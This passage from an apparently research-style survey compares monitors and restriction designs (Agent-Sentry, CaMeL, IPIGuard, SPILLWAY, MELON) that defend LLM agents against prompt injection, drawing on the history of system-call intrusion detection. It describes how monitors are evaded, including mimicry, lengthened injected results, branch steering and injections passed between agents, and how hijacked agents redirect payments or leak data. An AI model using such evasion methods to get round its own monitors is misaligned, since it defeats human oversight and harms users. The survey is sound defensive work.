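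A second check in TraceAegis uses rules that a language model has summarised from the same traces. It can catch a familiar sequence of actions that makes no sense, such as one that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. On simulated healthcare and procurement agents, TraceAegis achieved F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies detected. New traces can add relationships to the profile but not remove them, so the set of accepted orders can only grow.

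Agent-Sentry, which is unrelated to the similarly named AgentSentry, also records where each argument came from. Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, distinguish the user's request, trusted tools such as the user's contacts, and untrusted tools such as the inbox. They also record whether the agent copied the value, derived it or made it up. The monitor has three layers:

1. A classifier uses 17 measurements, such as the number of sensitive arguments from untrusted sources, to estimate the probability that a call is malicious. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes the rest to the next layer.
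2. A list of recipients, accounts and similar values from past harmless use allows a call if its sensitive values are both familiar and from a trusted source.
3. A language model compares any remaining call with the user's request and short excerpts of the outside text.

Forrest's detector learned only from normal use, but Agent-Sentry's classifier also learns from recorded attacks, so part of what it learns may be specific to those attacks. Sequeira and colleagues argue that an attacker controls an injection's wording but not the source of the resulting tool-call argument. However, the agent itself reports the sources, and an injection may have hijacked the agent. The monitor checks some of these reports against the original text, which reduces its reliance on the agent but does not remove it. Earlier detectors that relied on return addresses had a similar weakness, because an intruder could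 forge the addresses.

### New but legitimate tasks

On 5,380 traces that Sequeira and colleagues generated, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of harmless traces and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The classifier decided 96.1% of calls, and only 3.1% reached the language model. On the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the trained monitor still blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless traces. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar sequences of tools and to requests that leave details, such as the recipient, to be filled in from outside content.

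Another version, which uses rules instead of the classifier, did better on these tasks, allowing 79.1% of harmless traces and blocking 95.0% of attacks. The paper's headline figures for the two benchmarks, 95.1% and 94.3%, come from testing the rules on the same traces used to build them. Testing on separate traces gave 87.1% and 93.2%.

Sequeira and colleagues expect the language model to handle unfamiliar tasks until an operator updates the profile. But an unfamiliar call reaches that model only if the first layer marks it as uncertain. The classifier can misclassify a call with high confidence, and the rule-based version allows any call that matches none of its rules.

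### One payment, two monitors

Suppose an agent reads an electricity bill from a file and then proposes to pay $100 to an account number in it. One monitor derives a plan from the user's request, and another has a profile of the order in which the agent normally uses its tools and of the accounts it has paid before. The agent often pays bills, so reading a file and then making a payment matches the normal order.

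| User's request | Account in the file | Derived plan | Learned profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the bill | The company's new account | Allows | Flags |
| Pay the bill | An attacker's account | Allows | Flags |
| Summarise the bill | An attacker's account | Blocks | Flags |
| Summarise the bill | The company's usual account | Blocks | Allows |

The plan distinguishes a payment that the user wanted from one that the user did not, and the profile distinguishes a familiar account from a new one. In the last row, an injection has made the agent pay the usual company. The payment is normal except that the user did not request it. Using both monitors would catch this payment but would not separate the first two rows, where the request, the tools and the novelty of the account are the same.

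In both of those rows, Agent-Sentry's first two layers would find the call ambiguous and pass it to the language model. That model allows an account number from the ordinary text of a bill but blocks one from a passage that gives orders. The decision again depends on the wording of outside text, and Sequeira and colleagues concede that a realistic fake invoice could get through. Lim and colleagues encountered the same problem in their tests. When the user asked the agent to pay a bill, the language model that reviews refused calls approved a transfer to the attacker's account. They then added a filter that removes suspicious text and bars approval of any account number found in that text, and the model stopped approving the transfer.

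### How well learned profiles hold up

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that work from agents' traces, including TraceAegis and Agent-Sentry. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They built several detectors of their own to find out what happens when attacks are rarer.

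One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with measurements such as trajectory length. It detected 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19.2% of harmless trajectories. If 20 of every 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch about 15 of them and raise about 188 false alarms.

New tasks caused little trouble when they used familiar tools, but new tools caused much more. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, this detector's false positive rate rose to 65.7%. The rate for a neural network that reads the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the network's rate between about 5% and 7%, so part of the problem is avoidable.

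After training on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces, none of the detectors ranked hijacked traces from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, above harmless ones more reliably than chance. Detectors trained on AgentDojo did much better, but a text-based one was nearly perfect largely because almost every hijacked trace contained one of five fixed phrases. A detector can therefore score well by learning patterns that come from how a benchmark was made.

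Comparing actions with the user's request transferred better. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a language model the request and the agent's actions, but not the tool results, and asks it to find actions that pursue a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo traces and 3.8% of harmless ones, with no training on either benchmark. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about a third of its alarms would be correct. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so this result may overstate how well the monitor works elsewhere.

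There is very little evidence about adaptive attacks on learned profiles, because only one of the eleven evaluations, of a detector called Praetor, included an attacker who adapts. Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry on recorded traces with three fixed attack wordings, and it blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks, depending on the wording. They name mimicry attacks as a remaining weakness, because an attack can follow a normal sequence of steps and also appear to fit the request. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a model trained to locate the faulty step in a trajectory, using errors created by altering correct trajectories. It does not address attackers who try to look normal.

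Abbasi and colleagues came closest to testing mimicry when they varied the length of tool results, which an attacker partly controls. In AgentDrift, results in hijacked trajectories tended to be short, and the detectors had learned to treat short results as a sign of hijacking. When the researchers lengthened the injected results, the combined detector's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the neural network's fell from 68.2% to zero. They changed only the recorded traces and did not test whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent.

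## Restricting what a hijacked agent can do

The monitors in the previous sections try to recognise hijacked behaviour, and a mimicry attack succeeds when they fail to do so. The other defence is to limit the harm an accepted action can do, so that safety depends less on recognising the attack. Security researchers were already confining ordinary programs this way when the first mimicry attacks appeared, and agent designers have since adapted their methods.

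### Sandboxes for programs

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes Systrace, a sandbox that gives each program a list of permitted system calls and arguments. For example, the list for an internet name server lets it accept requests only on the port reserved for that service. Once the list is final, Systrace refuses and logs any call the list does not cover.

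Padding is useless against such a list because Systrace ignores the order of calls. Wagner and Soto's revised attack added an account to the password file. If the file server's list didn't allow writing to that file, Systrace would block this step whatever calls surrounded it.

Operators can create a list by running the program normally and recording what it does, much as Forrest and colleagues built their record of normal behaviour. The recording can miss legitimate actions, so Systrace can also prompt the user about each action that isn't on the list. A company that used Systrace to confine more than 200 users had lists for about 250 programs. The lists permitted an average of 71 different system calls each, out of the several hundred that Unix systems usually offer.

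An intruder who takes over a program can still misuse the calls its list permits. Provos acknowledged this and suggested logging permitted actions that could be harmful. Good lists also proved hard to write. About ten years later, the OpenBSD project, which had included Systrace in its operating system, called it difficult to use intelligently. The project named only one success, a sandbox for the part of its remote-login software that runs before a user logs in.

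### Control-flow integrity

A sandbox limits a program's requests to the operating system, but an intruder can still run any code inside the program. Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed a way to prevent this in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005). Their method analyses the program to produce a graph of every route its code allows, then adds checks that keep the program on those routes, even if an attacker can change anything in its data memory.

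Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination and need no check. But the program reads some destinations from memory, where an attacker may have overwritten them. Suppose a sorting function can call either of two comparison functions, one for ascending and one for descending order. The method puts the same label at the start of both and checks for that label just before the call. If an attacker has replaced the destination with an address that lacks the label, the program stops. But the attacker can still swap one comparison function for the other, because both have the right label.

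The same problem affects returns, since a function called from two places could return to the wrong one. Abadi and colleagues solved this by keeping a protected copy of the return addresses. The call-stack detectors of the time had to rely on addresses that an intruder could forge.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the labels appear nowhere else in the code, the program cannot change its own code, and it cannot run data as code. Abadi and colleagues proved for a simplified machine that, under these assumptions, an attacker cannot execute any instruction outside the graph. On real programs, the checks increased running time by 16% on average and 45% at worst.

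They also examined several well-known attacks and concluded that the method would have stopped nearly all of them. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and similar attacks, in which a program misreads an input, such as a web address, and launches a command shell through its own code, so it stays on permitted routes. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) combines restrictions on function calls with stack protection, which also keeps attackers from changing a function's arguments and local variables. Neither measure can correct a program whose design makes it do the wrong thing.

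### CaMeL on one task

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues applied similar ideas to agents in 2025 with CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. CaMeL uses two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to carry it out. The reader extracts information from outside text but has no tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

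*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a three-line plan. The plan would suit a request to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

| Line of the plan | What the interpreter does | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Read the "general" channel | Calls the tool and stores the messages where the planner cannot see them | The channel, which is untrusted |
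| Find Bob's address in the messages | Passes the messages to the reader, which has to return an email address | The channel, by way of the reader |
| Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address | Checks the call against the security policy, then sends the message or refuses | The text comes from the planner and the address from the channel |

The planner writes all three lines before the agent reads anything from the channel. If someone has planted an instruction there to send money to a stranger, the reader may follow it, but the reader can only return a value, and no line of the plan sends money. Rewording the instruction does not help the attacker, because the planner never receives it.

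A message that gives a false address for Bob is harder to deal with, because the plan includes sending a message and the attacker can influence where it goes. CaMeL therefore attaches a tag, called a capability, to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a tagged value inherits the tag. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an address that the reader took from an email stays marked as untrusted.

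Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call. One policy might forbid sending messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. Another might let secret text go only to approved recipients. The first policy would stop the message to the false address, but it would also stop a message to Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel and has the same tag. As with the altered bill, the tag shows that an outsider could have supplied the value, but not whether anyone has tampered with it.

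### What a fixed plan guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity for agents. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can make only the tool calls in that plan. The plan serves as the control-flow graph, but it is usually much narrower than a program's graph because the planner writes it for one request.

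Behaviour-comparison monitors let the agent propose any call and then check it. The set of calls MELON accepts even depends on the attacker's text, whereas CaMeL makes its plan before the agent reads that text. Like the server variants of Cox and colleagues, CaMeL protects through its design rather than by relying on a pattern in known attacks.

Outside text can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the plan is to email one person when a report is favourable and another when it is not, whoever writes the report can choose the recipient. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. More flexible plans leave more room for it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The planner cannot predict what will appear on the screen, so it writes a plan with loops and branches, and the agent chooses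 among them based on what appears.

A plan can also be unsafe without any attack. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose policy requires approval before an agent disconnects an important computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection step. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, turns the plan into a finite-state machine and searches it for a path that breaks the policy before the agent calls any tool. The planner can use any such path to repair the plan. Wagner and Soto used a similar search to find attacks. To keep the search finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

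The guarantee fails if untrusted text reaches a planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how this can happen when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In their test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details from a database, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database did not affect the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the details to an outsider.

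Their remedy sends instructions and outside data between agents separately, and the interpreter keeps the data away from the receiving planner. They tested it with five models on 949 attacks adapted from AgentDojo. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and none with the remedy. However, the attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. The remedy also closes the only route by which attacks had succeeded against agents with separate CaMeLs, which is stronger evidence for it.

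### The price of planning first

In the AttriGuard comparison on Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL stopped every attack, but the share of user tasks completed without an attack fell from 58% to 38%. The agent also took about 14 times as long per task and used 28 times as many output tokens. Under attack, however, CaMeL completed nearly the same number of user tasks as the undefended agent, because injections diverted the undefended agent from them.

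CaMeL loses some utility because its planner has to write code that handles tool results before it sees them, whereas an ordinary agent looks at each result and then decides how to use it. The planner therefore needs to know the format of the results in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to every tool description in their tests. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the slowness to writing the program, interpreting it, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the second model.

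CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 professional tasks in which a coordinator delegates work to four specialised agents. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping data separate between agents lowered completion for those two by less than one further point. With 112 tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by up to about nine points, so the size of the improvement is imprecise.

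These figures also leave out any loss of usefulness caused by security policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched the policies off because any particular choice would have affected the results, so they measured only the loss from a fixed plan. An operator who also wanted protection against false recipients would need policies, and these would block some legitimate calls as well.

### IPIGuard's graph of tool calls

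*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict plan. Before reading any outside text, the agent draws up a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow shows that one call needs the result of another. The agent marks any argument it does not yet know, such as the amount of a bill, and fills it in later. It then works through the graph in order.

A completely fixed graph would fail whenever a result showed that the agent needed more information. IPIGuard therefore lets the agent add read-only calls, but not calls that change anything. In an ablation with GPT-4o-mini, this exception raised benign utility from 52.58% to 64.95%.

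An and colleagues argue that extra reading is harmless, even if an injection caused it, and they regard visits to an attacker's website as having no real effect. This is debatable, because a request to open a web page can carry private information in the address. Lim and colleagues, by contrast, count fetching an injected address as a security event.

The graph offers no protection when the attack uses the same tool as the user's task, as when an injection changes the account in a payment the user requested. For these cases, IPIGuard prompts the agent to propose a separate decoy call for any instruction it finds in the tool results while filling in an argument. The software reports that it has run this call without actually running it, and the agent returns to the user's payment. With the reading exception in place, the decoy reduced successful attacks from 30 to 4 out of 629. But it works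 only if the model treats the injected instruction as a separate task, and a false account number presented as an ordinary fact contains no instruction to separate.

Four static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 0.69% of the time on average with IPIGuard and 13.16% without it. The agent completed 67.01% of harmless tasks with IPIGuard, about one percentage point fewer than without a defence. In the AttriGuard comparison, IPIGuard let through 3.43% of attacks on Gemini, and He and colleagues linked these failures to its unrestricted reading. But the agent completed 73.91% of harmless tasks with IPIGuard and only 57.61% without a defence. One reason was that Gemini often stopped to ask the user for the current time, and IPIGuard's fixed order of tool calls made this less common.

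The two studies report different slowdowns from IPIGuard. An and colleagues found that it doubled the time per task, to 13.9 seconds, while He and colleagues measured 103 seconds on Gemini, nine times as long as without a defence. The choice of model may explain much of the difference, since Gemini produced 15 times as many output tokens with IPIGuard as without it.

### SPILLWAY's check on destinations

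SPILLWAY does not use a plan. The agent works in the usual way, and fixed rules check where each message, payment or shared file would go. This adds much less overhead than CaMeL or IPIGuard. Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY with three models on AgentDojo's four kinds of agent. Average benign utility was 52.2% with SPILLWAY and 54.0% without a defence. In timed tests with one of the models, SPILLWAY added less than half a second per task. Lim and colleagues did not run CaMeL, because it replaces the agent's whole way of working.

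The rules treat structured fields as trusted, including an email's sender field, which an attacker controls when sending the email. Lim and colleagues tested this with 126 cases in which the malicious emails came from the attacker's own address. No attack succeeded against SPILLWAY, but only one of the 126 had worked on the undefended agent. In that case, SPILLWAY's filter removed the injected text, and the agent never proposed the attacker's email. With the filter off, the agent proposed it, but the rules blocked it because the attacker's address also appeared in the injected text. The test therefore shows little about an attacker who gets past the filter and avoids repeating the address.

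SPILLWAY was also tested against replayed attacks that other researchers had optimised against different defences. None of the 389 attacks in the main set succeeded, although four of them had served as examples when the rules were written. In two further sets of 144 banking attacks, two attacks succeeded in one set and none in the other. These are static tests of SPILLWAY, since nobody revised the attacks in response to its refusals.

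### Where a monitor still helps

All these restrictions control which actions an agent can take or where their effects can go. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's report and email the summary to a manager. If the supplier has put false figures in the report, CaMeL follows its plan, SPILLWAY finds that the recipient is correct, and the manager receives the false figures. Lim and colleagues state that no check on destinations can catch such content.

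Permitted calls can also leak information. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandboxed agent with permission to send email can still send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's tags record who may read each value, so it can prevent some of these leaks, but only if an operator has written a suitable policy.

A monitor that tests whether calls depend on the user's request adds little when the plan is fixed, because every call in the plan already comes from that request. The values in those calls are the main remaining uncertainty, and comparing them with a record of normal use can help, for example by revealing an unfamiliar account number. A monitor that checked only these values would make far fewer decisions than one that judges every call, so it should raise fewer false alarms.

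Monitors are also useful for tasks that can't be planned in advance. IPIGuard is designed not to take new actions from a to-do list, and An and colleagues advise users not to make requests that require this. An operator who wants an agent to handle such requests has to let outside text influence its actions, so safety again depends on recognising which actions are harmful.

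## What the system-call history predicts for agent monitors

If agent monitors repeat the history of system-call detectors, tests on known attacks should make them look better than they are. Attackers should be able to exploit whatever a monitor does not observe, and stricter monitors should raise more false alarms. Evading a monitor should limit what an attacker can achieve, and defenders are likely to rely more on restricting what agents can do. The evidence from agents supports some of these five predictions better than others.

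### Results on known attacks overstate protection

Stide detected 96.9% of published attacks on average, but the padded trace that Wagner and Soto found produced no mismatches. Agent defences show a similar gap. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success against MELON rose from 0% in a static test to 82% in an adaptive one. Defences that do not compare behaviour have the same problem. Spotlighting, for example, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success against it as low as 1% in static tests and over 95% once the attack adapted.

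Known attacks may also be easy for the model itself to resist. He et al. suspect that developers now train models on the best-known wordings. Without any defence, two old wordings hijacked Gemini in 1.47% and 0.23% of cases, while two wordings made to look like messages from the user each succeeded in about 33%. Testing a defence only on the old wordings would credit it with resistance that the model already had.

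A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily better, because it may repeat the same attack many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training agents on more injections made them easier to hijack.

The system-call history predicts the direction of the error but not its size. AttriGuard's rate rose from 0% to only 6.56% with Gemini, although its designers ran that test themselves.

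### What a monitor does not observe sets its limit

pH ignored the arguments of system calls and whether they failed, which gave an attacker most of the freedom needed to disguise an attack. MELON ignores the agent's replies, and 48 of the 66 missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined worked through a reply. AttriGuard cannot tell a genuine account number from an altered one, because nothing it checks differs between them.

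He et al. expect another blind spot where agents work only with code or other formal notation. AttriGuard weakens commands by rewriting them as neutral statements. This works in ordinary language because commands and facts usually have different forms. In code, the same structure can express both, so rewriting is less able to separate them.

MELON's worst results have a different cause. In the adaptive attacks, the harmful tool calls were visible to MELON, which allowed them because they did not reappear in the masked run. Recording more about each call would not correct this error. Return addresses helped system-call detectors because the program's code determined the correct addresses, but nothing determines how a hijacked agent must behave when its request is masked.

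### Stricter monitors raise more false alarms

On the name server that Inoue and Somayaji studied, a longer window sharply raised false alarms when the monitor used a record of complete runs. With a record of pairs, false alarms rose from 0.26 a day with a window of six calls to 2.65 with a window of 16, which was still fewer than with complete runs and the short window. But the record of pairs left more room for mimicry. With a window of 16, it accepted about 8 × 10²⁰ different runs, compared with about 7,400 for the record of complete runs.

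AttriGuard shows the same tendency, though weakly, since the agent failed only a few more harmless tasks under its strictest rewriting. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so ordinary that text detectors could not flag them without also flagging a lot more harmless text.

MELON's similarity threshold is an exception, since changing it hardly affected the results. MELON's false alarms came from tasks in which both runs proposed the same call, and adjusting the threshold does not help in those cases.

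### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate means little without the base rate, the share of cases that contain an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of positive results are correct, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

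For a monitor, let *p* be the share of tasks that contain an attack, *d* the share of attacks it detects and *f* its false positive rate. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

*P*(attack | alarm) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Axelsson applied this to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that figure would fall only to 58%. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every intrusion.

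Suppose that one agent task in 1,000 contains an attack, and that a monitor detects every attack but has MELON's false positive rate of 9.28%. In 100,000 tasks, it raises 100 real alarms and about 9,271 false ones, so about one alarm in 94 is real. The table gives the share of real alarms at other rates, still with perfect detection:

| False positive rate | Attack in 1 task per 100 | Attack in 1 task per 1,000 | Attack in 1 task per 10,000 |
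|---|---|---|---|
| 9.28% | 9.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

AgentDojo has too few harmless tasks to show whether a monitor reaches the lower rows. It has 97, and a monitor that flags none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 3%. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless tasks with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

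The true base rate is also uncertain. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July 2026 report by the security company Check Point, in which detections of indirect prompt injection approached 1% of observed prompts. At that rate, about one in ten of MELON's alarms would be real. But the figure is per prompt rather than per task, and the detections may include false alarms and attacks that would have failed.

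MELON's false-alarm rate would depend on how often users delegate decisions to outside text. It might be close to zero for someone who never does, but someone who runs an agent from a shared to-do list might see a false alarm in most tasks.

Mimicry lowers the share of alarms that are real, because it prevents real alarms without reducing false ones. In the example with one attack per 1,000 tasks, about one alarm in 930 would be real if adaptive attackers reduced detection to 10%.

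### Asking the user instead of blocking

When a monitor blocks every call it flags, a false alarm can make the user's task fail. In the example, the monitor blocks about 93 legitimate tasks for each attack it stops. If every false alarm makes a task fail, blocking is worthwhile only when a successful attack would do more harm than 93 failed tasks. That may be true of an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not of one that only books meetings.

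He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call. The same share of alarms would be real, but each false alarm would waste less time. If answering a question takes ten seconds and losing a task wastes ten minutes, 94 questions take about as much time as one and a half lost tasks. Confirmation would then be worthwhile against much less harmful attacks, provided the user recognised them.

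Users may stop paying attention, though. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would answer about 94 questions in 50 days, and only one would concern an attack. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the total to about two. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm when half of its warnings are false. If a user approves nine out of ten attacks from habit, even a detector that flags every attack stops only one in ten.

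Unlike Axelsson's security officer, the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. Most people would notice a request to invite a stranger, but few would recognise an altered account number. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs, in which a malicious tool led an agent to send a user's message history to an outsider. The agent seemed to be sending an ordinary message through a tool the user had already approved. A confirmation therefore helps only if it shows the user the detail that is wrong.

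### Mimicry narrows what an attacker can achieve

Wagner and Soto had to give up the interactive command line to get past pH, and changed the password file instead. They also described an attacker who waits inside the program until the detector would accept the harmful calls, which may never happen. If it does, the program may behave abnormally when it resumes after those calls, so the attacker has to risk a late alarm or make the program freeze or crash.

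There is some evidence that agent monitors narrow attackers' options. Every adaptive attack that succeeded against AttriGuard made the agent open a website, which is usually less harmful than a payment. But MELON seems to have narrowed attackers' options very little, since adaptive attacks achieved AgentDojo's attack goals in up to 95% of cases.

Attack success rates are a poor measure of narrowing because they count every goal equally. If *h*(*m*) is the harm that an attack *m* does, the worst that an undetected attacker can do is

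max *h*(*m*) over all *m* in *A* ∩ *M*,

where *A* contains the behaviour that the monitor accepts and *M* contains every successful attack. Comparing this with the maximum over the whole of *M* would show how much harm the monitor prevents. A tester could approximate it by ranking goals by harm and letting the attacker choose among them. Few studies do anything similar. Even Gao and colleagues, who searched exhaustively for attacks on system-call detectors, looked for the shortest accepted attack rather than the most harmful.

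### Defenders come to rely more on restriction

Researchers have proposed many ways to restrict agents, but these designs are only indirect evidence of what operators use. CaMeL appeared in the same year as MELON, so its designers did not wait for behaviour comparison to fail. SmarterArticles advises companies to assume that their agents will be compromised and to design for it, but this advice doesn't show what companies do in practice.

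Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past text detectors even when the detectors were combined, so adding another detector is not a dependable remedy. This gives operators a reason to restrict what agents can do instead. But CaMeL's restrictions reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, and OpenBSD's developers found Systrace hard to use well. This prediction is the least tested of the five.

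### Where the analogy weakens

The attacker in 2002 had already taken over the program and could make any system call directly. An attacker using prompt injection has to get the model to act, and the model may ignore the injection, which favours the defender.

Wagner and Soto's attacker could also simulate the detector and work out an accepted trace in advance. Nobody can do this exactly for an agent, because its output varies. He and colleagues saw occasional differences between runs even with the models' randomness set as low as possible. They think the main reason is that providers may send requests to different systems. An attacker therefore cannot be sure that an injection will work on a particular victim. This matters less to an attacker with many targets, because an injection that works on 1% of agents would hijack about 100 if 10,000 read it.

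The same uncertainty hurts the defender. When a search of pH's record found no match, that proved that no amount of padding could hide that version of the attack. Nobody can list what an agent would do in response to every possible text, so no comparable search exists for an agent monitor such as MELON, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one.

Attackers often cannot see the user's request either. This helps the defender, particularly with MELON, because to evade it an attack has to behave differently in the run that contains the request. The advantage shrinks when the request is easy to guess, as with an invoice.

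Attackers benefit from being able to reword an injection. In 2002, an attacker could use padding to create many versions of an attack, but the record of normal behaviour still ruled out some system calls altogether. A behaviour-comparison monitor does not judge an injection's wording directly, so an attacker can try any number of phrasings until one makes the agent behave in a way the monitor accepts.

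Requests also leave room for interpretation, whereas a program's code fixes what the program can legitimately do. A monitor has to accept many ways of carrying out a vague request, which enlarges *A* and helps the attacker, who has more legitimate behaviour to imitate.

Finally, stide was a table of sequences, so an attacker could not use written instructions to make it accept a new one. Many agent monitors use language models, which may share the agent's weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues found that one attack could fool both the agent and the model guarding it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three text detectors and 71% of the time against a fourth. A shared weakness usually favours the attacker, although attempts to give instructions to AttriGuard's rewriting and judging models failed. In MELON it helps the defender, because MELON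 detects an injection only if the model also follows it in the masked run.

### Whether real attackers adapt

Most of the injections Google found on the public web in its April 2026 study were crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's description of sites that tried to make AI assistants delete all of a user's files. Google thought these attempts were unlikely to succeed, and most of the site owners it found had not copied the more advanced techniques researchers had published.

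The search method makes this result less reassuring. According to SecurityWeek, Google searched for known injection patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a similar search by the security company Forcepoint, whose systems flagged pages containing well-known phrases. Such searches can miss attackers who have adapted, so although they show that crude attacks are common, they don't show that sophisticated ones are rare.

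Other reports suggest that the attackers are becoming more serious:

- Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026. It also described attackers planting configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions, so that one success lasts.
- Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency.
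- Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents.

These attackers are adapting to what agents can do and what they remember, and those who hide text from human readers are also adapting to people. Neither is evidence that attackers are adapting to behaviour-comparison monitors, which they have little reason to study unless the agents they target use them.

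People who defend deployed systems expect the attacks to improve. Gavish, of Google's security team, says the threat is constantly evolving. According to daily.dev's summary of the web study, Google warns that automation will make attacks cheaper, and so probably more frequent and more sophisticated.

### What it is worth to raise the attacker's costs

The software developer Simon Willison considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an adversary will search for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it by running a cluster of processors for a day, however difficult the computation is. By this standard, MELON only makes attacks take more effort, and perhaps not much more, since half of the successful attacks in the 2026 retest took about ten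 attempts or fewer.

The case for monitors rests on the attackers that most agents face today. Many of them reuse old wordings, and MELON works well against those with most models. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider text detectors limited but useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. MELON also made handwritten injections less successful in most settings of their contest, and an attacker who has to write each one by hand may well give up or choose an easier target.

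Which view is right for a given agent depends partly on how many victims can share the cost of one attack. If an attack costs *C* to develop, works on a share *s* of the agents that read it and earns *v* each time, the attacker breaks even after reaching

*N* = *C* / (*sv*)

agents. With a cost of $5,000, a success rate of 1% and a gain of $50, that is 10,000 agents. A monitor that made development ten times as expensive would raise it to 100,000. This could protect a company's internal agent, which few outsiders can reach or practise on, unless one success there is worth a great deal. It would do less for a popular assistant with millions of users, where an attacker can buy a copy, practise on it and spread the cost over far more victims.
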